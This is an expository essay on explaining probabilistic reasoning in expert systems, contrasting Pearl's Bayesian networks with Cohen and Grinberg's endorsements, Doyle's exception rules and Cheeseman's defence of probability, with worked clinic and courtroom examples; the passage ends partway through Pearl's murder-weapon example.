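# Explaining Probabilistic Reasoning Step by Step: Graphical Models, Numerical Models and Their Rivals

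## The question and the probability it rests on

Probabilistic reasoning means calculating how strongly to believe something, such as that a patient has a certain disease, from inconclusive evidence. Cohen and Grinberg (1983), in *A Theory of Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty*, argued that when a computer program holds its beliefs as numbers, people cannot see the reasoning that produced them. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, held that a program can calculate with probabilities in steps that each have an "intuitively meaningful interpretation", so a person can follow the reasoning as well as read the answer.

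### Why users wanted reasons

The dispute dates from the era of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that stored specialists' knowledge of a narrow subject and used it to give advice. The best known, MYCIN, came from a group at Stanford and gave advice about infections and the drugs to treat them. It used rules of the form "if these findings, then that conclusion".

As its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's ability to explain its reasoning began almost by accident. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings the group noticed that the same rule in English would tell a physician, at least in part, why the program was asking a question. Randy Davis then turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to trace a question up to the program's topmost goal,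 and added HOW, which traced the reasoning back down. The developers also credit a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group at MIT had built a program for acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry was still dissatisfied with it. He wrote that experts who are to use and improve a program must be able to see the steps of a deduction and the facts behind it, so that they can correct them.

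Physicians seemed to agree. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) asked 146 of them to rate fifteen possible demands on a medical advice program, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The study was a questionnaire, so it shows what physicians said they would want. Of the respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 came from Stanford and its surroundings. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers. Others have relied on the result rather heavily. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) cites it as an experiment showing that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice they do not understand.

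Reciting rules did not always give them that. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe an exchange in which a user asks whether MYCIN treats a certain blood infection with the antibiotic carbenicillin. The program answers that the first choice is carbenicillin together with one of several other drugs. This reports the rule accurately but does not explain that physicians combine the two drugs because they reinforce each other.

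Probability seemed an even harder case. MYCIN expressed uncertainty with "certainty factors", numbers attached to its rules, but later work showed that these factors were inconsistent. Lacave and Díez prefer Bayesian networks, which Pearl proposed, because the numbers in them have a clear interpretation and a theoretical justification. But they concede that a method that follows the laws of probability is harder to explain than one that imitates people.

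### One patient and one X-ray

Suppose 1,000 smokers come to a chest clinic and 100 of them have lung cancer (the figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). The X-ray looks abnormal for 90 of those 100. It also looks abnormal for 90 of the 900 who don't have cancer, because other things cast shadows too. So 180 smokers have an abnormal X-ray, and half of them have cancer.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. P(abnormal | cancer), read as "the probability of an abnormal film given cancer", is 0.9 here. Among these smokers, P(cancer | abnormal) is 0.5. The two are easy to confuse, so an explanation should make clear which of them a number stands for.

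Bayes' rule leads from the one to the other. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the abnormal film it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A smoker's odds of cancer before the X-ray are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Multiplying them by 9 gives even odds, or a probability of 50%. If only 1% of non-smokers at the clinic have cancer, their odds before the X-ray are 1/99. An abnormal film multiplies these by the same 9, giving odds of 1/11, or a probability of about 8%. The likelihood ratio separates what the film contributes from what the physician had reason to believe beforehand.

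If a second radiologist also calls the smoker's film abnormal, multiplying by 9 again would give 90%, but Pearl warns that this works only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed. This condition is called conditional independence. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning A does not change the probability of B. Two radiologists looking at the same film do not meet the condition, because a harmless shadow that misled the first will often mislead the second.

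### From one patient to a network

Suppose the clinic also records bronchitis, which smoking makes more likely. The four yes-or-no variables are now smoking, bronchitis, lung cancer and the film. A joint distribution gives the probability of each of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of their values. These probabilities must add up to 1, so any fifteen of them determine the last.

We can answer any question about the four variables by adding and dividing entries in the joint distribution. If 40% of patients smoke, smokers with an abnormal film make up 0.072 of all patients, and smokers with both an abnormal film and cancer make up 0.036. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 50% again. But a full table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for thirty variables. Pearl also objects that people readily judge how likely a patient with one disease is to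 develop one complication, but hesitate over the probability that many things are all true together. He concludes that human knowledge is built from small conditional statements, not from the entries of the full table.

Conditional independence allows small statements to replace the table. With the figures below, learning that a patient in the clinic has bronchitis raises the probability of cancer from 4.6% to 6.1%, but only because it makes it more likely that the patient smokes. A physician who already knows whether the patient smokes learns nothing more about cancer from the bronchitis. The example similarly assumes that smoking affects the film only through cancer. A radiologist might dispute that, and an advantage of the method is that it makes the assumption explicit.

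A Bayesian network writes such assumptions down as a graph. Each variable is a node, and arrows run to it from its "parents", the variables on which it directly depends. No path of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Each node carries a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For the clinic the whole network is this:

| Variable | Parent | Probability of "yes" |
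|---|---|---|
| Smoking | none | 0.4 |
| Bronchitis | smoking | 0.6 for smokers, 0.3 for non-smokers |
| Lung cancer | smoking | 0.10 for smokers, 0.01 for non-smokers |
| Abnormal film | lung cancer | 0.9 with cancer, 0.1 without |

The joint distribution is the product of the local tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

So the probability that a patient smokes and has bronchitis, cancer and an abnormal film is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0216. Specifying the full joint distribution this way takes seven numbers instead of fifteen.

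The saving grows quickly as variables are added. In *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, Charniak (1991) builds a five-variable network about whether his family is at home, which needs 10 numbers where the full table needs 31. When he joins a second copy to it, the network needs 21 numbers and the full table 1,023. The clinic example is a simplified version of a standard teaching example by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter, which Derks and de Waal (2021) use in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*. The original also includes tuberculosis, a recent visit to Asia, shortness of breath and a node for "tuberculosis or cancer". Its eight variables need 18 numbers instead of 255. These savings depend on having few arrows into each variable, since a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers.

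The arrows a network needs also depend on the order in which the builder adds the variables. Pearl imagines several independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the builder starts with the coins, the only arrows run from each coin to the detector. If the builder starts with the detector, every pair of nodes needs an arrow, although the distribution is the same. Pearl suggests that people tend to agree on the structure of such networks because they all put causes before effects. MYCIN's rules ran the other way, from symptom to disease. The mathematics doesn't make an arrow causal, though. Lacave and Díez point out that a link has causal meaning only when the builder is modelling a real mechanism.

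Local tables also cannot contradict one another, because any set of proper local tables in a Bayesian network defines exactly one joint distribution. Probabilities specified in other ways can conflict, even when they look harmless. Charniak gives the example of P(a | b) = 0.7, P(b | a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, P(a) would be 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 1.17, which is impossible. The designers of PROSPECTOR, another early expert system, had to invent techniques to handle such conflicts. The definitions of Bayesian networks have hardly changed since Charniak's account. *BayesL* (2025), which presents a logical language for checking these networks, still treats a network as a compact form of the full joint distribution and inference as a query to it.

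### What there is to explain

Someone at the clinic who asks for an explanation could want several things. Lacave and Díez distinguish between explanations of the model, the evidence and the reasoning.

Explaining the model means displaying what it contains before it is applied to any patient, for instance by printing "smoking makes bronchitis more likely" beside the two probabilities. This helps experts find mistakes, and Lacave and Díez report that developers debugged the medical network HEPAR-II this way.

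Explaining the evidence means finding the values of the unobserved variables that best account for the observations. A scenario is one full assignment of values to all the variables. Suppose the clinic knows only that a film is abnormal. The most probable scenario is a non-smoker with neither disease, whose film looks abnormal for some reason outside the model. Its probability is about 30%, and the next two scenarios have about 16% each. This scenario is a good answer to "what probably happened?", but it would leave a physician puzzled about why the program had just raised the probability of cancer from under 5% to 30%.

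Answering that question requires an explanation of the reasoning, which describes how the evidence changed a belief. According to Lacave and Díez, it may also cover why the program did not reach a conclusion that the user expected, or what it would have concluded from other findings (8% for a non-smoker with the same film). It can deal with one node and its neighbours (the micro level) or with whole paths from evidence to conclusion (the macro level). Derks and de Waal keep this scheme and add explanations of decisions, which cover whether users know enough to act and what else they should find out.

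Cohen and Grinberg disagree with Pearl mainly about reasoning. They also disagree about the model, because they doubt that anyone knows what the numbers meant when the expert supplied them.

### Three tests

"Can probabilistic reasoning show its reasons?" is too loose a question to settle. It becomes more tractable as three narrower ones.

*Do the inputs mean something to a person?* The 0.9 probability of an abnormal film given cancer means something to a radiologist, who can say what it counts, compare it with the clinic's records and object to it. It is also fairly stable, whereas the probability of cancer given an abnormal film varies from 50% to 8% depending on the patient's smoking. Pearl prefers probabilities of effects given causes partly because they are stable in this way. But inputs can seem more meaningful than they are. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*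 that the weights in a simple linear model seem to measure how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome, yet the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

*Does every intermediate step mean something?* A meaningful step is an intermediate result that a person can read as a statement about the subject and judge for plausibility. "An abnormal film is nine times as probable with cancer as without it" qualifies, but a running total halfway through adding half a billion table entries does not. The test applies to the method of calculation, so two programs that always give the same answer may get different marks. Pearl's later paper *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* repeats his claim that his method passes, on the grounds that its steps are "conceptually meaningful" because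 each involves only variables with related meanings.

Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. He distinguishes it from "simulatability", which requires that a person can take in the entire model at once and work through it in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these notions. The difference matters for networks because one with a thousand nodes might be readable at every step but far too large for anyone to hold in mind, and Pearl's claim requires only that the steps be readable.

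*Can a person trace the result to its sources?* A result is traceable if a person can tell which evidence and assumptions it rests on and how much each contributes. At the clinic, the probability of cancer is 4.6% for a patient about whom nothing is known, 10% for a smoker, 30% for a patient with an abnormal film, and 50% for a smoker with an abnormal film. A physician who has all four figures knows what to reconsider if the patient turns out never to have smoked. A program that keeps only the 50% is opaque afterwards, even if its steps were sensible while it ran. A complete log of half a billion additions would make the result traceable but would be almost unreadable, so steps and sources need separate tests.

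### Meaningful, humanlike and likeable

None of this requires a program to think as people do. Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe the classic strategy of expert systems as emulation. If the program reasons like a person, its reasoning should seem familiar and be easy to explain. They object that there was surprisingly little experimental evidence that rules with certainty factors described human thinking any better than probability did, and that a program that succeeded in copying people would also copy their well-documented errors. They ask, "Are we forced to choose between the unreliable and the inexplicable?" and propose to keep the sound probabilistic calculation and look for better ways of explaining it.

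Wallis and Shortliffe, who worked on MYCIN, had argued similarly that a program's approach need not be identical to an expert's, so long as its strategy and steps are understandable and seem logical. The physicians in the survey also rated simulating their own thought processes at only 0.64, well below explanation. Pearl's paper blurs the distinction a little, because he presents his networks as a model of how humans draw inferences and uses that to motivate the design. His claim that the steps are meaningful could still hold if people don't reason this way, since nobody needs to multiply odds in their head to judge whether a likelihood ratio of 9 is plausible for a chest film.

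An explanation can satisfy people without being meaningful. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security payments. One group received no explanations. Another received empty ones, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual. The third received useful ones, such as that this person has a long lifespan and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years for the group given useful explanations, 3.05 for the group given empty ones and 2.87 for the group given none. (The difference between useful explanations and none was not statistically significant on this measure, but it was for the bonuses participants earned.) Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the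 program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

People's sense of having understood is also unreliable. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants saw line plots that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlights marking the part of each plot that supposedly drove the decision. Depending on the group, the highlights overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants then had to predict the AI's decisions on new plots. The 70% and 55% groups did worse than the 100% group, while the result for the 85% group was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, participants' own ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group whose highlights were fully correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

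## The charge that a number hides its reasons

When Cohen and Grinberg wrote in 1983, most programs that handled uncertainty worked much as MYCIN did, using a formula to combine the numbers on their rules. Cohen and Grinberg object to what such a program has thrown away by the time it reaches a conclusion. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. A degree of belief is a summary of the reasons for and against a statement.
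2. Nobody can recover the reasons from the summary.
3. So a program that holds only the number cannot treat different kinds of evidence differently.
4. Such a program can report how it reached a conclusion, by listing the rules it applied, but not why it believes the conclusion.

They also make two older complaints, that a single number does not show how precise it is and that it does not distinguish disbelief from a lack of evidence.

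### From 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.48

The example comes from investment advice. An expert gives 0.6 to the rule that an elderly client has a low tolerance for risk, and 0.8 to the rule that a client with a low tolerance for risk needs a high proportion of bonds. For an elderly client, the program multiplies the two to get a degree of belief of 0.48 that the client needs a high proportion of bonds.

Someone who sees only the 0.48 cannot tell which step was more doubtful, since 0.8 followed by 0.6 gives the same product, or why the expert chose 0.6. It may be that 60% of the elderly people in some sample disliked risk, but Cohen and Grinberg think the number more often expresses a belief that the expert formed by weighing reasons. Suppose the reasons were that retired people cannot earn back a loss, but that some of them have more money than they will ever spend. If this client turns out to be very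 rich, the second reason should carry more weight, but the program cannot adjust for that because it has only the 0.6.

If we read the numbers as probabilities, the multiplication also hides an assumption that Cohen and Grinberg don't mention, namely that none of the 40% of elderly clients who don't dislike risk need bonds. If half of them do, the probability is 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, not 0.48. The builder of a Bayesian network would have had to supply the share of these clients who need bonds, because the table for "needs bonds" has an entry for each value of its parent. So part of the trouble comes from the format of the rules, not from the use of numbers.

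Programs of the time did very little with the numbers. EMYCIN, a general-purpose system derived from MYCIN, dropped a conclusion if the certainty factor of the evidence was below 0.2 and otherwise treated all evidence alike. It did not distinguish an eyewitness report from hearsay if both had a certainty factor of 0.7.

### Endorsements

Cohen and Grinberg propose storing the reasons themselves, as labels called endorsements. An endorsement records something about a piece of evidence, or a step of inference, that affects how far to trust it. It might record that a value is direct evidence, that it rests on an assumption, or that two sources corroborate it. Truth maintenance systems already recorded what supported each conclusion, but they did not distinguish between kinds of support.

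The program needs rules for ranking these labels. In most contexts it should rank eyewitness testimony above circumstantial evidence, corroboration above contradiction, and inference above assumption. It also needs rules for passing labels from premises to conclusions. By default a conclusion inherits all the labels of its premises, but there are exceptions. An average usually should not inherit the label "extreme" from one of its figures. If one of two corroborating sources is inaccurate, the conclusion need not inherit that label, but if both are, it should carry a warning that errors may have compounded.

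One example is FOLIO, a program that interviewed clients about their assets and recommended how to invest them. FOLIO estimates a client's interest income at $35,000, using an assumed interest rate, but the client says it is $40,000. The program could treat the difference as unimportant, use either figure or their average, and label the result "arbitrarily derived". It could use the client's figure, because direct evidence ranks above an assumption and today's interest rates are a poor guide to a year's income. Or it could keep both figures in case later information helps to choose between them.

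Suppose the program uses the client's figure and calculates a total income of about $95,000. The disputed $5,000 was a seventh of the interest income but is only about a twentieth of the total, so the program returns to the original conflict and uses the average for this purpose. It then estimates the tax bracket at 50%, while the client estimates 45%. It concludes that the bracket is "high", which is certain enough for choosing investments but not for filing a tax return. A client could follow this reasoning and dispute a reason such as "I used your figure because mine assumed that today's rates would last". But this is a worked example, and Cohen and Grinberg do not report that a program carried it out.

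### Ranking mixed reasons

A label has no effect until the program has rules for using it. Cohen (1985), in *Two Endorsement-based Approaches to Reasoning About Uncertainty*, concedes that labels such as "could be a mistake" are "only tokens" that must be given a meaning. He describes a program that infers a user's plan from the user's actions. Plan 1 consists of steps *a*, *b*, *c*; plan 2 of *b*, *d*, *e*; and plan 3 of *d*, *f*, *g*.

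The user does *a* and then *b*. The evidence for plan 1 is that no other plan contains *a* and that people prefer to continue what they have started. The evidence against it is that *a* may have been a slip and that *b* could also be the start of plan 2. Plan 2 has only evidence against it. One rule for combining the evidence dismisses the possible slip because the right step followed *a*. A more cautious rule dismisses it only if *b* fits no other plan. With these rules, the program can model two advocates who agree about the evidence but disagree about how strong it is.

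Plan 1 wins easily here because nothing favours plan 2. But suppose the user's third action is *d*. Either *d* was a slip and the user is still following plan 1, or *a* was a slip and the user is two steps into plan 2. Plan 1 now has two points for it (only plan 1 contains *a*, and *b* followed *a*) and one against. Plan 2 has one for it (*d* followed *b*) and one against. Counting the labels favours plan 1, but that means giving every label a numerical weight of one. It would help to know how often users slip on the first step and on the third, but the labels cannot record that. An expert could not easily rank every mixture of labels in advance either. Ten labels make 1,024 possible sets and more than half a million pairs of sets to compare, although general rules would settle many of the comparisons.

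In *RES*, a paper from the early 1990s, An, Bell and Hughes point to the same weakness in the main example of Cohen's 1985 book. The anthropologists Alan Walker and Richard Leakey had three forms of early human skull from Kenya and wanted to know how many species they represented. One hypothesis treats the massive-jawed skulls and a slighter form as the males and females of one species. Another pairs the slighter form with the large-brained skulls, which would mean that females had roughly half the brain capacity of males. Walker and Leakey thought the first pairing more likely. According to An and colleagues, the endorsement model cannot express this judgment because it has no way to state how strong an argument is. They quote Cohen's admission that leaving out relative weights "can limit the usefulness of the endorsement-based approach". They propose letting an expert compare arguments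 in pairs without assigning them numbers.

Cohen and Grinberg, in *A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning About Uncertainty*, regard some gaps in the ranking as a virtue. They imagine a drunk's eyewitness account opposed by a dozen respectable but circumstantial stories. If the two are not comparable, they argue, the program should have no rule for comparing them, whereas numbers make all evidence look comparable when it isn't. They may well be right about the evidence, but a court still has to reach a verdict, and either verdict treats one side as weightier.

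### What became of endorsements

Cohen reported in the abstract of his dissertation, *Heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, that numerical degrees of belief "have not proved necessary" in SOLOMON, a program that implemented part of his theory. In *Strong & Weak Methods*, Fox (1985) saw many insights in the work but repeated Cohen's own worry that it might "be too cumbersome to be useful".

Cohen's group tested GRANT, a program that matched research proposals to funding agencies by following links between topics (such as dietary sodium being part of diet, or atherosclerosis being a cardiovascular disease). An expert helped specify which chains of links to trust, or "endorse". Over 23 proposals, GRANT found on average 80% of the agencies that an expert judged good, while about 32% of the agencies it found were not good. The 80% is probably too high, because the expert chose only from the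 fifteen or so agencies per proposal that a cruder search turned up. The test measured only how well GRANT searched, and Cohen says that endorsements of this kind had not yet been shown to help with explanation.

By the end of 1986, Cohen had turned to the question of what a program should do when it is uncertain (*Steps Towards Programs that Manage Uncertainty*, 1986). His group's medical program, MUM, planned questions, tests and treatments for chest and abdominal pain. A physician who suspects angina after an inconclusive electrocardiogram may start treatment because it is cheap and has no serious side effects, and because relief of the symptoms would be evidence of angina. The exact degree of belief hardly matters to that choice. MUM used only seven named levels of belief, from "confirmed" through "unknown" to "disconfirmed", and each disease had its own rules for combining them, so an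 expert could correct the rules for one disease without changing the others.

The following year, *Modifiable Combining Functions* (Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy, 1987) described a method that used numbers again. An expert supplies degrees of belief for the clear-cut cases, and a formula fills in the others. The paper's example is whether a patient's history fits angina. Characteristic chest pain together with risk factors gets 1.0, the pain alone 0.95, the risk factors alone 0.25, and neither gets 0. For a patient with a probability of 0.5 for the pain and 0.75 for the risk factors, the formula gives 0.59, assuming the two are independent. If the expert thinks the answer should be closer to 0.75, the person building the system can overwrite that one entry.

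This is close to conceding that numbers need not hide much if an expert can see them and argue with them. But Cohen and colleagues overlook that overwriting the entry hides a contradiction in the expert's answers, which the probability calculation exposes. Although they blame the low figure on the assumption of independence, with the expert's own four values no degree of dependence between pain and risk factors would raise it above about 0.61. An expert who insists on 0.75 is therefore contradicting one of the earlier answers.

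Another proposal, *Reasoning With Uncertain Knowledge*, attaches numbers to the endorsements, so that the program can give both a figure and the reasons for and against.

### Doyle's exceptions

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, agreed that numbers hide reasons, but he concluded that an expert who gives a rule a degree of only 0.3 knows of many exceptions and has not listed them. He had noticed that experts state a rule readily and then hesitate over its number, or give a different number on another day. Builders had also reported that changing the numbers by up to 30% made no difference to the performance of most systems.

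His rules therefore have the form "A without B gives C". The program concludes C if it has established A and has not established anything in B. One investment rule of the period recommended high technology, to degree 0.8, for clients in a 50% income bracket who study the market. Doyle would drop the 0.8 and list the exceptions. The expert need not think of them all at the start, because a rule can carry one open exception, "unless something defeats this rule". When the program gets a test case wrong, the expert adds a rule that defeats the first in such cases. Doyle calls the resulting conclusions reasoned assumptions. He argues that they also give better explanations, since a program that displays its numerical rules can only "explain numbers with more numbers", while his can show which assumptions an unlikely conclusion depended on and what would count against it.

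He also shows how to recover degrees of belief from such rules. The program finds every set of conclusions that the rules allow and halves a set's weight for each extra statement in it. Suppose the rules allow *p* or not-*p* and, if *p* holds, *q* or not-*q*. The possible sets are {not-*p*}, {*p*, *q*} and {*p*, not-*q*}, with weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The degree of belief is therefore 1/2 for *p* and 1/4 for *q*.

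These figures depend on how many statements the expert wrote down, not on how often anything happens. In the chest clinic, one rule might predict an abnormal film for a patient with cancer, and an opposing rule a normal one. Doyle's method would assign one half to each, whether the clinic's records showed abnormal films in 90% of such patients or 60%. He acknowledges that some probabilities come from measurement or long experience, and that breaking them down into cases may be impossible or impractical. He suggests combining them with his rules but does not explore how.

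### Cheeseman's defence of probability

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) replies to Cohen and Grinberg by name. Cheeseman agrees that a computed probability is a summary, convenient for making decisions, and that it contains no information about its origin. He also agrees that a program often has to keep track of the evidence behind a judgment to revise it, and says that using Bayes' rule requires this anyway. He therefore accepts the first two premises, but he denies that they call for a replacement for probability. In his view a probability is always a measure of belief given particular evidence, so the theory already included a record of that evidence, and "endorsements" is a new name for that record.

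He also argues that the record is not enough without the numbers. A ranking can identify the best-supported hypothesis but cannot show that this hypothesis is unlikely. Walker and Leakey had five hypotheses about their skulls and preferred the one with three species. If the probabilities were 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the top-ranked hypothesis would still probably be wrong. Someone who has to choose one hypothesis can still use the ranking, but someone who could decline to choose needs to know that the top hypothesis is probably wrong.

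Cheeseman also answers older complaints. MYCIN's developers had described an expert who agreed that three findings supported a streptococcal infection to degree 0.7, but not that they supported the opposite to degree 0.3. Cheeseman replies that everyone had forgotten the probability before the findings. If it was 0.01, the findings raised it to 0.7, which is a likelihood ratio of about 231 in favour of streptococcus. They lowered the probability of the opposite from 0.99 to 0.3, so the 0.3 is only what remains of the initial doubt.

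Cheeseman partly concedes the objection about precision. Before seeing any output from a box that produces decimal digits, we give a probability of 0.1 that the next digit is a 7. After 10,000 digits in which each numeral came up 1,000 times, we still say 0.1, but we no longer expect further digits to change that estimate. Cheeseman would record the difference with a second number, a standard deviation that starts large and falls to about 0.003. Someone who must bet now needs only the probability, but someone who could first collect more evidence also needs the second number. The standard deviation also partly answers Cohen's later concern with action, though it shows only that more evidence might help, not which test to order.

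The third premise fails for Bayesian networks. An eyewitness report and a piece of hearsay are separate nodes with separate tables, and both stay in the network while Pearl's method passes their effects along. The program can therefore treat them differently even though both are represented with numbers. The fourth premise fails too, because "this finding is 231 times as probable if the patient has the infection" is a reason for believing something, and a program that keeps its likelihood ratios can give it.

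Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged advocates of rival methods to name anything those methods could do that probability could not do better. According to Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, the standard response to a proposed example is to "extend the conversation" by adding a variable for whatever kind of uncertainty the number seems to leave out.

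### The eyewitness and the double

Cohen and Grinberg described a real case that tests this reply. A court convicted a man on eyewitness testimony, despite his alibi, but another man who looked very much like him had committed the crime. When the police caught the second man, the testimony lost its force, although the witness had not changed it. Cohen and Grinberg found it hard to imagine how existing programs could reason this way. Eyewitness testimony relies on the assumption that people look different from one another, and a degree of belief does not record that assumption.

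The numbers in this example are invented. Everything apart from the witness, including the alibi, gives odds of 1 to 4 that the accused is guilty, or a probability of 0.20. The witness would identify him with probability 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.01 if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which raises the odds to 22.5 to 1 and the probability of guilt to 0.96. But if the accused has a double in the area, the witness might identify him with probability, say, 0.5 even if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, the odds are 0.45 to 1, and the probability of guilt is 0.31.

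A modeller can get both answers from one network by adding a variable for whether the accused has a double. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the variable makes almost no difference until someone finds the double:

| State of the model | Identified if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variable for a double | 0.01 | 90 | 0.96 |
| Double possible (1 in 1,000) | 0.0105 | 86 | 0.96 |
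| Double found | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 |

(This assumes that the existence of a double does not itself change the odds of 1 to 4. Any evidence that the second man did it would push the probability lower still.)

Probability can represent how the testimony loses its force, in steps a juror can understand, but only if the modeller thought to include a variable for lookalikes beforehand. A network without that variable has nowhere to enter the news about the second man, so the program will still output 0.96. A person can add the variable afterwards, but then the person has done the reasoning that Cohen and Grinberg wanted from the program.

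Their own method has much the same limitation. The program would keep the label "eyewitness", which would help someone find the conclusions to reconsider, but it would reconsider them itself only if somebody had written a rule about doubles. Cohen, Davis, Day and colleagues (1987) came close to admitting this in *Theory of Endorsements and Reasoning with Uncertainty*, which discusses the rule "If it's raining, then take an umbrella". The rule assumes that the person wants to stay dry and that the umbrella works. Adding these as conditions does not help, because one can always think of further assumptions. They would have the program preface its conclusions with "As far as I know". Doyle's open exception has a slight advantage, because his rule need not mention doubles. Whoever learns of a double can add a rule that defeats the identification without changing anything else. In the network,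 they would have to add a node and replace the 0.01 with two figures.

Marvin Cohen's *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, from the mid-1980s, proposes a program that treats numerical statements as assumptions, tracks them, and re-examines them when lines of evidence conflict. A firm alibi conflicts with a firm identification, so such a program could have re-examined the witness's reliability before anyone had heard of a second man. But the program looks for the fault in a list of possible reasons attached to each rule, so it would not suggest a double unless the list included that possibility.

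The charge is therefore sound against a program that keeps only its final figure, but it applies to a network only for the numbers in the tables. The 0.01 sums up all the ways in which a witness might pick out an innocent man, such as bad light, a poor memory, a leading question from the police or a lookalike. A modeller can give any of these its own variable, but cannot do the same for causes that nobody has thought of. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) distinguishes the design of a probability argument from its numerical inputs and locates the difficulty in the design. He writes that the real challenge for artificial intelligence is to build systems that can design such arguments themselves.

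## Inference as messages between related propositions

Pearl argued that people's ability to follow a program's reasoning depends on how the program calculates with its network. The most direct way is to use the joint distribution. Pearl concedes that this has an advantage he calls transparency, which is that anyone can check a joint distribution for contradictions. If no entry in the table is negative and the entries add up to 1, the distribution describes a possible world.

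Numbers attached to the links of a graph are harder to check than local tables, and they create two problems that local tables avoid. The numbers can conflict even when they look reasonable, as in Charniak's example, and if the builder supplies too few, some probabilities remain undetermined.

Pearl denies that calculating from the joint distribution resembles reasoning. He writes that on the textbook view, inference is "merely arithmetic tedium". With thirty yes-or-no variables, finding the probability of one of them means adding up about 537 million entries in that distribution. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* also says that the entries are very small numbers that do not correspond to events people can reasonably contemplate.

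Pearl's alternative, which he had first worked out for trees in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), uses the network itself to do the calculation. Each node acts as a small processor that holds its own table and exchanges messages only with its neighbours. When evidence arrives at a node, the node updates its numbers and sends messages to its neighbours, which do the same, until the numbers stop changing. Pearl thinks people reason similarly, because our short-term memory is limited and our attention is narrow.

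Pearl keeps two kinds of support separate so that neighbouring nodes don't drive each other's probabilities up indefinitely without new evidence. Otherwise, a stronger belief in a disease could make its symptoms seem more likely, which could then make the disease seem more likely still.

### Support from above and from below

In a tree, every node except one (the root) has exactly one parent. Take any node B. Some of the evidence lies at B or below it, among its descendants, and the rest lies elsewhere in the tree. Every path between the two parts runs through B, so they are conditionally independent given the value of B. Bayes' rule then gives, for each value b,

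P(b | all evidence) = α × P(evidence below | b) × P(b | evidence elsewhere)

where α is the number that makes the results add up to 1. Pearl calls the last factor the causal support for b, written π(b), and the middle factor the diagnostic support, written λ(b). This is the odds form of Bayes' rule extended to variables with more than two values. The causal support replaces the odds before the evidence, and the diagnostic support replaces the likelihood ratio.

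A node can work out both from what its neighbours send it. If A is the parent of B, the rules are:

- *Diagnostic support at B.* Multiply the messages from B's children, value by value. The children's evidence is independent once b is fixed, so the probabilities multiply.
- *Message from B up to A.* For each value a, add up P(b | a) × λ(b) over all values of B. This is the probability of the evidence below B if A has the value a.
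- *Message from A down to B.* Multiply π(a) by the messages that A has received from its other children, and rescale. This is A's belief without B's own contribution.
- *Causal support at B.* For each value b, add up P(b | a) × (message from A for a) over all values of A.

The root has no parent, so its causal support is its probability before any evidence. An unobserved node with no children has a diagnostic support of 1 for every value, which favours none of them. An observed node has a diagnostic support of 1 for the observed value and 0 for the others.

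Leaving out B's own contribution stops the runaway, because what B sends up to A does not come back down to B as if it were new evidence. New evidence therefore passes through the tree once, in time proportional to the longest path, and the nodes can act in any order. Each update takes little computation, about 30 multiplications by Pearl's count for a node with three values and two children.

### The murder weapon

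Pearl's example is a trial with three suspects, one of whom has definitely committed a murder. The police have found the weapon, which has fingerprints on it. The network is a chain, with arrows running from the killer's identity to the last person to hold the weapon, and from there to the laboratory's reading of the prints. The killer was probably the last to hold the weapon, so the table for the last holder assigns a probability of 0.80 to the killer and 0.10 to each of the other two suspects.

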